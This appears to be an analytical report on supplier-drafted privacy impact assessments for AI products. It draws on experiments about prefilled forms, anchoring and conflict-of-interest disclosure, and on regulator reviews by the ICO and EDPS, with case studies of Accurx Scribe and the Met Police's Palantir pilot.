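| Why does this practice want a scribe? | Customer fact | Answered for the practice: better consultations and less typing |
| Which patients will it affect? | Customer fact | Mentions children and other vulnerable groups, and leaves patient numbers to the practice |
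| What could the practice do instead? | Customer fact | Left to the practice |
| Do clinicians check every note before saving it? | Customer fact | Describes on-screen reminders and relies on clinicians to check |
| How can a patient refuse? | Customer fact | Mentions the right to object and leaves the arrangements to the practice |
| Is it necessary to record consultations? | Judgement | Left mostly to the practice |
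| Is 30 days a proportionate time to keep the notes? | Judgement | Answered: yes |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Judgement | Rates every residual risk as low, but leaves the final sign-off blank |

Accurx's division of the work is better than the one in many full drafts, since it leaves alternatives, consultation and the lawful basis to the practice. But Accurx still answers some questions that only the practice can answer properly.

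### Where the case is strong and where it is weak

The case for supplier drafting is strong for facts about the system. A practice filling in Scribe's retention period itself would probably ask Accurx for it. The main danger is that the supplier leaves out something unflattering. For example, Accurx reviews samples of Scribe's output to analyse error rates, but the template's section on accuracy gives none. A practice should ask for them. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026) includes a letter that practices can adapt to request compliance and assurance information from scribe suppliers.

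Asking the supplier for information works better when the customer can refuse to buy. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, an IT director described a vendor that called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before purchase, so she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers had no such power, and purchases went ahead without the information. Colorado's new law will help customers somewhat because it requires suppliers to provide reasonably understandable documentation. But Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* notes that the documentation must also protect trade secrets, so suppliers and customers will probably still argue about what is proprietary.

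The case for letting the supplier draft is much weaker for facts about the customer. Accurx rates the likelihood of harm from inaccurate transcripts as "remote" for every practice that uses its template, although that likelihood depends on each practice's patients and staff. Penrose Health, a GP group, promises in its *Ambient Voice Technology (Scribes) Privacy Notice* to tell patients before a scribe is used and to let them refuse without any effect on their care. Accurx also can't know whether another practice does the same.

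One argument for supplier drafting is that a supplier sees far more practices than any one customer does. Accurx's reviewers look into why clinicians edited Scribe's notes, so they may know about common mistakes that a new customer hasn't seen yet. That is a good reason for the supplier to send warnings and suggest questions, but the practice still has to find out whether the warnings apply to it.

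The supplier's interest in the sale matters most in the parts of the assessment that require judgement. Fieldfisher advises anyone assessing an AI product to consider whether a less intrusive method would do, and not to use the technology just because it is available. Ordinary dictation software might serve the practice just as well, but few suppliers will say so in a draft.

The 30-day retention period is a smaller example of the same problem. A longer period gives clinicians more time to check a note but leaves more for an intruder to steal. Accurx describes 30 days as the period "deemed appropriate" for clinicians to review their documents. A practice whose doctors finish their notes the same evening might consider a week enough.

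Accurx also fills in the judgments of residual risk. Its template lists seven risks, rates each one "low" after safeguards, and marks each "Yes" under "Measure approved" before the practice opens the document. Earlier in the template, Accurx lists bias among the known concerns, but the risk table has no row for it, so a practice that adopts the table unchanged approves the scribe without rating that risk.

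## How can a supplier's draft change what the customer decides?

A supplier's draft can change the customer's decision even if every sentence in it is true. The supplier chooses what the assessment covers, which test results to include and what rating each risk starts with, and the customer edits from there. For example, Accurx's risk table has no row for bias.

### Six ways a draft can lean

Suppose a council wants to buy software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. Tenants report faults by app, email or phone, the software scores each request, and the repairs team works down the list. The case is imaginary, including the sentences and figures quoted from it below.

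The supplier can limit the assessment to its own product. It might write, "This assessment covers the ranking software, from the arrival of a request to the display of its score." A neutral assessor would write, "This assessment covers the repairs service, including what happens to tenants whose requests stay low on the list." The supplier has an honest reason to prefer its version, since it can't see what the repairs team does with a score. But most of the harm to tenants would happen after the score appears. The EDPB's form includes a question about what the customer left out and why, but this helps only if someone at the council notices how narrow the supplier's scope is.

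The choice of evidence can have a similar effect. A draft could reassure the council by reporting that, in testing, the software agreed with surveyors on 94% of requests. A neutral assessor would add that agreement fell to 70% for requests in limited English, and that nobody has tested the software on this council's homes. The 94% figure also doesn't show how well the software recognises emergencies. If 20 in every 1,000 requests are real emergencies, the software could agree with surveyors on 940 requests and still get all 20 emergencies wrong.

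A risk the supplier leaves out of the draft gets no rating, no safeguard and nobody responsible for it. The supplier might write, "The main risks are unauthorised access, loss of service and inaccurate scores." All three belong in the assessment, but someone who had spent a week answering the repairs phone would probably add, "Tenants who describe a fault briefly or calmly may wait longer than tenants who know which words sound urgent."

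The supplier's starting rating can also influence the customer's. Where the supplier writes "Likelihood of an urgent request getting a low score: remote", a neutral assessor would write "Unknown until the council has compared scores with surveyors' judgements on its own requests". An official who distrusts "remote" may move it up one step and feel strict enough, but might have chosen a higher rating on a blank form. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting value anchoring. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a demonstration by Russo and Shoemaker. They asked people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treat the result as a year, and decide whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. When people then guessed the actual year (451), their guesses leaned towards the year made from their phone number. Unlike a phone number,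 a supplier's rating is relevant to the question, so an official has more reason to stay close to it.

The supplier can also present planned safeguards as existing ones. It might write, "Staff check every low-scoring request within 24 hours, so the residual risk is low." A neutral assessor would write, "The council intends to check low-scoring requests but has not assigned anyone to do it, so the risk at launch is medium." Whether the checks happen may depend on staff time. If the software gives 300 requests a week a low score and each check takes five minutes, the council needs 25 hours of staff time a week. A supplier has little reason to calculate this, and the council may not do it either if the draft says the checks already happen.

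Finally, the supplier can describe the harm as a problem that its product already addresses. It might write "Risk: inaccurate scores. Safeguard: we retrain the model every month", which neatly pairs a technical problem with a technical solution. A neutral assessor might write "Risk: a family spends another winter with mould because its request stays low on the list. Safeguard: a surveyor visits any home where a child has breathing problems, whatever the score." Retraining could make the scores more accurate on average without helping that family.

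### Who decides what counts as an impact?

This last route is the hardest for a customer to notice, because the supplier does name a risk and offer a safeguard. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), explain why suppliers can take it so easily. They studied impact assessments in fields such as the environment, human rights and privacy, and concluded that an "impact" is something institutions agree to measure as a stand-in for harm. For example, an environmental assessment measures pollutants in a river but not the illness of someone who drinks the water, although preventing illness is part of its purpose.

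Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a longer report on the same research, gives an example from hiring. The impact might be a difference in an algorithm's error rates for men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job. A supplier can measure and reduce the impact without learning much about the harm. A system can also do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. Perfectly accurate facial recognition could still frighten people away from a protest, and testing its accuracy would not show that.

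Metcalf and colleagues describe a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which a stand-in for harm took the place of the harm itself. Officials there used software to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The software predicted whether the agency would receive another report about a child or place the child in foster care. Both are responses by people and agencies to suspected harm. As the political scientist Virginia Eubanks pointed out, a child could suffer without either happening, and a family could attract reports because neighbours or officials treated it unfairly. An assessor who checked only how well the software predicted reports and placements would miss both problems.

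Their other main example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility carried out with the company. The consultants followed the accepted human rights frameworks. Under the right to security, they recorded that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, they did not mention the refugee crisis that had prompted the study, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, so a reader could go through the whole list of impacts without learning what had happened to the people affected. The exercise still had some effect, since Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military after the assessment and public pressure.

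Metcalf and colleagues give three reasons why a company that develops an algorithmic system can't judge whether its own assessment is complete. Its idea of compliance may gradually become the accepted one, it can measure only what it has built the product to record, and no outside body can make it change the system. The third reason is weaker when a customer is buying, because the council can demand changes or walk away before it signs the contract. But the council gives up much of that advantage if it uses the supplier's list of impacts to decide what to demand.

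A neutral assessor wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Metcalf and colleagues argue that regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities each know too little on their own. The council's tenants, for example, would know things about waiting for a repair that neither the supplier nor a consultant would think to ask about.

### Do people correct a form that someone else filled in?

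A customer can edit a supplier's draft, so the final assessment depends heavily on which errors the customer bothers to fix. Research on tax returns offers some evidence, because many tax authorities now fill in part of the return and ask the taxpayer to check it. Müller (2019), in *Experimental Studies on Tax Compliance Behavior*, reports an experiment she ran with Martin Fochmann and Michael Overesch at the University of Cologne.

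The 213 participants, mostly students, first earned money by solving number puzzles in six short rounds. They then filed a tax return with one income field for each round and paid 25% tax on whatever they declared. Each participant had a 30% chance of an audit, and anyone caught underreporting had to pay the missing tax plus a penalty of the same amount. Everyone could check their true income, which they had written down after each round and could also call up on the screen.

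Some participants got a blank tax return, and others got one already filled in correctly, which they only had to check. A third group got a return with three of the six figures too low, which would lower their tax, and a fourth group got one with three figures too high. Participants could change any of the numbers.

| What the form showed | Average share of true income declared |
|---|---|
| Blank fields | 72.2% |
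| Correct figures | 87.7% |
| Figures that were too low | 71.1% |
| Figures that were too high | 91.9% |

Participants cut 92% of the figures that were too high. They raised only 67% of the figures that were too low, left 6% alone and lowered the other 27%. The low figures were on average 52% below true income before the changes and 29% below it afterward, so participants closed less than half of the gap. When a figure was wrong by no more than half of true income, the typical change was close to zero. Participants left few figures untouched, so some participants were probably correcting these smaller errors while others made them worse.

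The participants knew about the errors, so carelessness can't explain much of this. *Less cheating?* (Fochmann, Müller and Overesch, 2018) suggests that a prefilled form changes how wrong dishonesty feels. Replacing a correct figure with a false one feels like cheating, whereas leaving a false figure in place feels more like failing to fix somebody else's mistake. The prefilled figures affected the participants who disapproved most strongly of tax cheating. They declared 97.5% of their income when the figures were correct but only 66.7% in the fields where the figures were too low. Among the other participants, the differences between the forms were not statistically significant.

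A risk rating that is too low suits a manager who wants the council's new software to go live, because correcting it could mean more safeguards, a delay or a conversation with the regulator. A rating that is too high causes trouble straight away, so someone will probably challenge it. If officials behave like the participants, they will remove excessive caution from a draft more reliably than excessive optimism. Even a conscientious official may let a low rating stand, because the supplier wrote it and the official only has to leave it unchanged.

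The same experiment also supports using prefilled forms, because correct figures raised the declared share by 15.5 percentage points compared with a blank return. *Combating overreporting of deductions in tax returns* (Fochmann, Hechtner and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports less evasion when the deductions were prefilled than when the form was blank. In a second experiment by Müller, 158 people completed half-filled returns. They were more honest in the correctly prefilled fields than in the blank ones, but wrong figures made no difference. So an accurate draft may well produce a better assessment than an empty form would, but it is difficult for the customer to know whether the draft is accurate.

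Studies of real tax returns suggest that what a drafter includes or leaves out affects what people report. Müller summarises a Finnish study by Kotakorpi and Laamanen, which found that taxpayers claimed more deductions when the authority prefilled their returns but reported significantly fewer of the items it had not prefilled. In Denmark, Gillitzer and Skov found that the number of deductions claimed doubled when the authority began to fill in charitable donations, apparently because many people had never got round to claiming them. People seem to treat a partly completed form as a guide to what belongs on it. An official who receives a list of risks from a supplier may likewise review those risks without looking for others.

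### What do readers make of silence?

In theory, a supplier can't hide bad news from a careful buyer by keeping quiet, because the buyer will infer it from the silence. Economists including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in 1981. Suppose five suppliers have products that deserve quality scores of 1 to 5, one each. Each supplier knows its own score and can publish it or keep quiet, but can't lie.

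If all five suppliers stay silent, a buyer can only assume that each product is average, a 3. The suppliers with a 4 and a 5 therefore gain by publishing. The buyer then knows that any silent supplier has a 1, 2 or 3 and lowers its guess to 2, so the supplier with a 3 now gains by publishing too. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the supplier with a 2 publishes as well. Only the worst supplier has nothing to gain by publishing, so the buyer should treat silence as a sign of the lowest score.

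Many people don't reason this far. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the idea in a simple game in which one player chose whether to show information to another. The informed players showed good news and hid bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The informed players' expectations of how the others would respond were accurate on average, and they based how much they hid on those expectations. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

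The lesson for the council would be to treat a missing error rate as a bad one until the supplier shows otherwise. That may be unfair to a small supplier that has never measured it. The theory doesn't require the council to ask for the error rate, but it can, and it is useful to know before signing if the supplier has never tested for it.

Omissions are harder to notice in a real assessment than in the game. The players knew there was one piece of information and could see whether the other player had shown it. A 30-page draft contains hundreds of facts and leaves out an unknown number of others, and the customer would have no way to tell from the draft alone that, for example, a sentence about tenants with limited English was missing.

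### Does it help to label the draft as the supplier's?

Research on conflicts of interest gives reasons to doubt that printing "drafted by the supplier" on the first page would be enough to make the official careful. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes a study in which people estimated a value, such as that of a jar of coins, with the help of an adviser. The estimators earned more if they were accurate, but some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

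Estimators who were warned about the conflict still didn't discount the advice enough, and advisers gave more biased advice once the conflict was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned, and that some exaggerated on purpose to offset the discount they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both explanations further.

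Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), a review of this research, describes experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decline in private. A practice manager who has had three friendly video calls with a supplier's account manager may feel the same pressure. The practice manager would find it easier to question the draft with colleagues first than on the next call.

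Other researchers got more encouraging results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when people could punish bad advice. Sunita Sah found that disclosure can remind doctors and other professionals to put their clients first.

Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave their advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. Real advisers are more often biased than dishonest, and they can usually defend what they said. Cain has a stake in this dispute, since he ran the experiments that the newer ones challenge. But the objection is good, and it suggests that a label would work better for some parts of a supplier's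 draft than for others. If a supplier writes that its software deletes recordings after an hour and they are still there the next day, the customer can prove the statement false. If the supplier rates a harm as "remote" and it happens, the supplier can reply that "remote" meant unlikely, not impossible.

Reputation may restrain suppliers even without a label. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Suppliers of consultation scribes do compete, and GPs talk to each other. But while practices can easily compare prices or note quality, they might take years to find out that a competing supplier's risk ratings were more honest.

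A label is still useful because it shows a regulator or the next manager which judgements came from the supplier, but it is not a substitute for checking them. Many suppliers already include a sentence telling the customer to review the draft, and the advice experiments raise the possibility that such a sentence makes the drafter a little less careful.

### A worked illustration

Reviewers can catch a false statement more easily than an omission, because they can check what the draft says but can find an omission only by thinking of the missing point themselves. The numbers in this example are invented to show how much this difference could matter.

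Suppose the supplier's draft for the council contains three false statements: the software works equally well in 12 languages, all the data stays in the UK, and every member of the repairs team has completed the training. It also omits three risks. Staff may make mistakes when typing up phone requests, some tenants have stopped reporting faults because nobody came last time, and a complaint about a headache may be the only sign of a faulty boiler. Suppose also that the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each false statement and a 20% chance of thinking of each omitted risk.

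An average of 0.6 false statements and 2.4 omissions will survive the review. The reviewer will have caught half of the problems and may have written a page of corrections, but four-fifths of the remaining problems are risks missing from the document. The chance that at least one omission survives is over 99%.

The council could add a second, equally able reviewer who works separately, or give its one reviewer a checklist that raises the chance of catching each omission to 60%.

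| Review | False statements left | Omissions left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.60 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| Two separate reviewers | 0.12 | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| One reviewer with a checklist | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |

With these numbers, the checklist beats the second reviewer if it raises the catch rate for omissions above 52%. The second reviewer mostly finds false statements that the first would have found anyway. In practice, a second reviewer could help even less, because two people from the same department tend to overlook the same things.

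### From the laboratory to an organisation

None of these experiments tested whether officials approve an AI risk assessment that they should reject. Participants in the tax study kept the money they saved, knew the true figures and took a few minutes to decide. A council official gets no cash for leaving a rating at "low", which should make them more honest than the participants. But they often have no true figure to compare the rating with, which should make them worse at spotting errors. They may also have weeks to ask questions. The percentages therefore can't be applied to councils or GP practices, but the direction of the effects probably can: people are slow to correct mistakes that suit them, and they aren't suspicious enough when information is left out.

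Organisations also make decisions in groups, which may not make those decisions more honest. In an experiment from Müller's thesis, conducted with Martin Fochmann and Nadja Wolf, 189 participants played employees of a company's tax department. Part of their pay depended on the company's profit after tax. Sometimes they decided alone how much income to declare, and sometimes three of them discussed it in an anonymous chat and then voted. The groups declared less than the individuals did. Their messages were mostly about the risk of getting caught, and these arguments strongly influenced the decision. Participants who later decided alone again were less honest than they had been before joining a group, though more honest than the groups.

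Members of a project team who all want the software could persuade one another to accept a low risk rating in much the same way. But everyone in the experiment gained from the same choice, whereas a data protection officer usually doesn't gain from the purchase. Including one such person might change the discussion considerably.

A language model may also write the first draft, for either the supplier or the customer. If the supplier gives the model its product documents, the draft will probably have the same narrow scope as those documents and omit the same risks, in longer and smoother prose. A council that runs the model itself can choose the questions and ask for risks that the supplier's draft doesn't mention. It would still have to tell the model how the repairs team works, and someone would need time to read the suggested risks and check whether they are real.

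Defenders of the present system can reasonably argue that a trained officer with a good checklist will do better than a student in a laboratory. An officer who has read 50 assessments knows which sections suppliers tend to leave thin. Jin and colleagues' finding gives this some support, because the players trusted silence too much when they lacked repeated feedback. But an officer gets feedback only if someone reports back. If the council approves the software and a tenant's request sits at the bottom of the list for months, the officer who accepted "remote" may never hear of it. Even an officer with ten years' experience may have had very little feedback.

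Expertise seems to help less against the influence of starting ratings. Cain cites research in which anchoring affected experts as well as novices, and persisted even when people had a reason to resist it. As a simple precaution, the officer could rate the main risks before opening the supplier's draft. The officer's ratings might be worse than the supplier's, but the differences would show where to start asking questions.

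A checklist helps mainly by making omissions visible. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, for example, has a space for performance figures, so anyone can see when they are missing. But a checklist can't reveal a risk its writers never thought of, so whoever writes it has some of the same power as whoever writes the draft. If the council's checklist came with the software, the officer could answer every question and still miss the family with the mould.

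## How good are the assessments that organisations approve?

Many of the assessments that organisations approve are poor. Regulators in the UK and the EU have read samples of DPIAs and found blank risk sections, scores without reasons, and no proper analysis of how people might be harmed. Customers wrote at least some of these documents themselves, so a supplier's draft should be judged against what the customer would otherwise have written, which may be a page of yes and no answers.

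### Employers that buy hiring tools

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's ICO talked to more than 30 employers about how they automate recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) reports that many of them were probably letting software make important decisions about applicants with no meaningful human involvement. UK law requires extra safeguards for such decisions, and the ICO expects employers to do a DPIA before relying on them.

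The ICO's chapter *DPIAs* reports that several employers had no DPIA because they hadn't realised they needed one. At the others, most DPIAs concerned a tool from another company and tended to include little about how the tool worked, which hiring decisions the employer would use it for, or whether it would make those decisions or only support them. The ICO suggests that developers may know much more than the employers that buy from them. That would explain the thin descriptions of the technology, and a supplier could easily have added the detail. It wouldn't explain why employers wrote so little about which decisions they planned to automate, since they'd know that without a supplier's help.

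Several DPIAs were badly out of date and contained vague or inaccurate information. Others had large gaps, especially about safeguards, or gave almost no reasons for their answers. Many employers had not finished the risk section or had recorded no risks. Most of the DPIAs with an empty or unfinished risk section had no record of advice from the DPO, yet someone had signed them off.

The ICO describes an employer that used another company's psychometric test to grade applicants and decide automatically whom to interview. The employer's DPIA consisted largely of yes or no answers, left questions about security and international data transfers open, and identified no risks. A single member of its legal team had written, reviewed and approved the document, without pressure from a supplier. The ICO concluded that the employer had broken the law because it had not assessed the effects of what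 it was doing.

A second employer documented its risks better than the first but handled them worse. It used a chatbot to conduct first interviews, and AI to score them and choose which candidates went through. Its DPIA listed one "very high" risk and two "high" ones, with an overall residual risk of "very high". The employer then added no safeguards and didn't consult the ICO, although the law required it to. It had also answered "unsure" to the form's question about whether the rules on automated decisions applied.

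This was a bad decision, but the rating was useful because anyone who read the DPIA could see that the employer should have stopped. Accurx and Lending Agent Presenter give a residual rating of "low" to most or all of the risks in their templates. If a supplier had drafted this DPIA and done the same, the employer would have looked compliant, and a reviewer would have needed to know something about the chatbot to object.

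The ICO also saw good work from some employers, who had clearly identified risks and explained how their safeguards dealt with them. Some DPIAs included detailed technical information from the tool's supplier, which the ICO counts as good practice. This supports the case for getting facts from suppliers, though the ICO doesn't report whether any supplier had also written the risk ratings.

The ICO describes its findings with words such as "several", "many" and "most" and gives no counts, so readers can't work out a failure rate. The employers also took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. Employers with embarrassing paperwork may have stayed away, in which case the typical DPIA is worse than the ones the ICO saw. But some employers may have come forward because they were worried and wanted advice, which would tend to make the DPIAs the ICO saw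 worse than typical.

### The EU's own institutions

*EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents preliminary results from a survey of EU institutions, which provides the numbers that the ICO's review lacks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which is separate from the EDPB, oversees how bodies such as the European Commission and the European Parliament use personal data.

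The EDPS sent a questionnaire to 72 institutions and asked each for its last two DPIAs, or its last ten in the case of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. It asked only for DPIAs where the institution had decided not to consult the EDPS before going ahead. The EDPS could have received up to 168 documents and received 79. Thirty-one institutions replied that they had never done a DPIA or had none that fitted the request.

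| What the EDPS found | DPIAs, out of 79 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fell short on assessing risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 | 47% |
| Lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality | 15 | 19% |
| Recorded some input from the DPO | 45 | 57% |
| Recorded the DPO's advice on whether to consult the EDPS | 26 | 33% |
| Recorded consultation with representatives of the people affected | 3 | 4% |

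The first row is the most worrying, because assessing risks to people is the main purpose of a DPIA. Some institutions had assessed the wrong risks, relying too heavily on information security, which deals with leaks, break-ins and lost files. The EDPS reminds them that a system can harm people even when it works as planned. For example, a staff appraisal tool could keep its data safe and still mark people down for having been ill.

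Many institutions scored risks numerically without explaining how they arrived at the scores. Some identified a risk and then ignored it in the assessment. One referred to "possible measures" without naming any. The EDPS also warns institutions not to choose safeguards by simply copying documents from their service providers.

The decisions not to consult the EDPS therefore look doubtful. All 79 DPIAs came from cases in which the institution had decided not to consult, and in 37 of them it had not properly assessed the risks to people, so it could hardly know that those risks were acceptable. Yet several institutions explained that they had never consulted the EDPS because their safeguards always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had never expected many consultations, but it had expected more than it received.

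Inexperience may explain some of this. The institutions had completed 242 DPIAs between them since 2018, but 41 of the 72 had done one or none. An official who writes one DPIA in six years has little chance to get better at it, and might welcome a supplier's draft.

The template also affected the quality of the DPIA. Institutions sometimes spotted a risk during the short preliminary check that determines whether they need a DPIA, then left it out of the DPIA, often because the template had no good place for it. García Sánchez reports that bad templates invariably produce bad DPIAs, though good templates don't guarantee good ones. The best results came from checklists with written instructions, examples and counterexamples, particularly where the official had to give a reason for each ticked box. By contrast, Accurx's template marks every safeguard as approved before the practice has read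 it.

These figures describe public bodies, and the survey was not limited to AI or to bought systems. The sample also leaves out DPIAs that institutions sent to the EDPS, which may have been more careful. So the 47% is not an estimate for GP practices or private employers. But it shows that poor risk analysis is common even among organisations whose regulator provides guidance, which 70 of the 72 institutions said they used.

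### What academic research adds

Researchers have studied privacy impact assessments since well before the GDPR, but they have produced surprisingly little evidence about whether the assessments work. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews 45 studies of how organisations use these assessments, including DPIAs, in practice. The team searched four databases in November 2023 and began with 746 results, which two reviewers screened separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

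The team left out purely theoretical papers and papers that tested a method only on made-up cases. Even so, the collection is weak. The team checked the methods of 28 qualitative studies, mostly interviews and case studies, and found deficiencies. Only four studies were quantitative. The studies also contradict one another on basic points. For example, some researchers describe these assessments as widespread, while others report that practitioners rarely know or use them.

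Iwaya and colleagues cite a Dutch field study by van Puijenbroek and Hoepman of how people make these assessments, based on interviews with data protection officers (DPOs). Such interviews can reveal who takes part and what gets in the way, which a finished document may not show. But a DPO who helped to write an assessment isn't a neutral judge of its quality, and the study covers only one country.

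Studies published before 2016 also rarely considered what the GDPR would later require. Assessments from that period differed in what they set out to cover, and did not necessarily include risks to people's rights and freedoms. An assessment that counted as good in 2010 might therefore have been among the EDPS's 37 failures. The search also ended before most of today's AI products existed. Iwaya and colleagues conclude that the field still needs much more primary research of both kinds.

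### The Metropolitan Police and Palantir

A single published DPIA can show things that a survey can't, such as what an organisation knew when it went ahead. London's Metropolitan Police prepared one for a pilot of Foundry, the American company Palantir's data platform. The software combines records about the force's own officers and staff to look for misconduct, though the force describes the pilot as a way to bring together data it already lawfully holds so that it can identify concerns about standards, welfare or culture.

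*Met Palantir pilot* (Adshead, 2026), an article in the trade publication Computer Weekly, examined the DPIA. The pilot covers more than 50,000 people and includes health information, criminal offence data and information about vulnerable people. The force recorded in the DPIA that it was sharing extra data with Palantir because of the nature of the software and the breadth of the pilot's aims. It also answered no when asked whether it was using personal data only for the original purposes.

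The DPO's comments in the same document are even franker than those answers. The DPO noted that the force planned to share "a considerable amount of data" and questioned whether it was all relevant and necessary. It was also unclear what would happen to the data afterwards, and the DPO wanted to know whether Palantir would keep a copy and, if so, use it to train its models. In that case, Palantir would be using the data for its own purposes, and the force would need to know the legal basis for that and tell its staff.

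The DPIA also applies the Bank Mellat test, which British courts use to decide whether an interference with a fundamental right is justified. A court asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the result strikes a fair balance. Preventing police misconduct is plainly an important aim, and the DPIA accepts that examining certain relevant data may help. But it says that handing over all the data the force holds would fail the test unless the force could show why it needed each category.

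Meanwhile the pilot was running late. The original contract was due to end on 13 January 2026, when the force was due to delete the data. On 22 January, a note in the DPIA gave 1 April as the planned date for a first working version. On 12 March, another note recorded that there was still nothing to test, while the force continued to load more data. During those months staff bore the privacy risk, and the force could not test whether the software justified that risk.

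Computer Weekly asked the force about the lack of a competitive tender, the non-essential data, the unfinished security controls, the risks of using an American company, and what would happen to the data after the pilot. The force said it was "not going to provide this level of detail" and had nothing to add to its previous statement.

The force defended the pilot elsewhere, in a letter from its deputy commissioner, Matt Jukes, to London's deputy mayor for policing (*Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, 2026). She had refused to approve a larger Palantir contract worth about £25 million a year. Jukes wrote that the force had chosen Palantir for the pilot through a compliant government purchasing framework, on strong recommendations from two other police forces and NHS England, and that it had tried and failed several times to join up its workforce data without Palantir. He said the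 pilot had helped to identify undeclared associations, inappropriate relationships and serious corruption, as well as 7,000 anomalies that might indicate error or manipulation.

These results matter for proportionality, because many people would accept a considerable loss of privacy for police staff if the software exposed officers who were abusing their position for sex. But the results leave open the DPO's questions about what Palantir may keep and whether the force needed to share every category of data. The figure of 7,000 also doesn't show how many anomalies were clerical mistakes.

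Jukes also wrote that senior staff had spent a lot of time answering questions from the mayor's office about data protection and control in the larger contract. He presumed that the office was satisfied, because its refusal did not mention either issue. That inference is weak, because an office that rejects a contract over procurement does not need to list its other objections.

Nobody outside the force was clearly responsible for following up the DPIA. A member of parliament asked whether the DPO had reviewed and approved it again after the extensions and the extra data. Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, replied that her department doesn't review police forces' DPIAs and did not have the information (*Metropolitan Police*, 2026). The mayor's office later let the pilot continue for another 12 months while the force runs a new procurement open to a wide range of suppliers (Police Professional,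 *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot*). The dispute over trust has also continued. On 3 December, Jaffer (2026) reported in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* that the human rights group Liberty had told the London Assembly about low public confidence in the force's use of AI.

Adshead doesn't report who drafted the DPIA or whether Palantir helped, so the case isn't evidence for or against supplier drafting. It does show that an internal adviser did the job well and the project continued anyway. A supplier would have had little reason to write the DPO's questions, and without them an outside reader would have found it harder to see what was missing.

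The same force has also used a supplier's platform with no DPIA. In October 2026 the ICO reprimanded it and issued an enforcement notice over its use of Auror, a platform on which shops and police share information about retail crime. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that police staff created about 500 accounts without formal approval and uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. The missing DPIA was one of four infringements. The others concerned unlawful data sharing and the force's past and continuing failure to control which outside technologies its staff used.

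A regulator can establish fairly quickly that a DPIA doesn't exist, but to judge a weak one it has to work out what the DPIA should have contained. A signed supplier template would have made the Auror case harder to prove on that one point, but would not by itself have protected any of the 179 people.

### Does it matter who wrote the assessment?

None of these studies compares supplier-written assessments with customer-written ones. The EDPS survey comes closest. García Sánchez reports that some institutions had relied on service providers or outsourced the DPIA, and that none of the best practices came from an outsourced DPIA. This counts against outsourcing, but the outsourced DPIAs may have been written by consultants who had nothing else to sell, rather than by suppliers.

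The result could also be luck, since García Sánchez doesn't say how many DPIAs were outsourced. Suppose 8 of the 79 were outsourced, and the EDPS took its best practices from ten different DPIAs. If outsourcing made no difference to quality, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the ten was outsourced.

It also isn't possible to say whether the employers the ICO looked at did worse than the suppliers that left gaps in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets. A FactSheet is not a DPIA, and Kuehnert and colleagues used a different scoring method from the ICO.

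The faults the two regulators describe give some idea of what would change if more customers used supplier drafts. The ICO complains of blank sections and poor descriptions of the tool, and a supplier's draft would probably fix both. The EDPS complains of unexplained scores, too much attention to information security, and safeguards that came straight from service providers. Supplier drafts could easily make these faults more common while giving the assessments a finished look. An inspector who checked only for blank sections would record an improvement even if the faults the EDPS describes had increased.

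Comparing existing DPIAs by author would not settle whether authorship affects quality, because authorship is correlated with other things that affect quality, such as the size of the organisation. Researchers would also struggle to collect enough DPIAs and identify who wrote them. Only 8 of the 72 EU institutions have a policy of publishing theirs, and the EDPB's draft form has no field for who wrote which part.

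To see how misleading this could be, imagine 100 large organisations and 100 small ones that each complete a DPIA. The large ones produce a good DPIA 70% of the time and the small ones 30% of the time, whoever writes the first draft. Suppose that 80 of the large organisations write their own, but only 20 of the small ones do. Then 62 of the 100 self-written DPIAs will be good, compared with 38 of the 100 that suppliers drafted. The supplier-drafted DPIAs look much worse, although in this example supplier drafting had no effect on quality.

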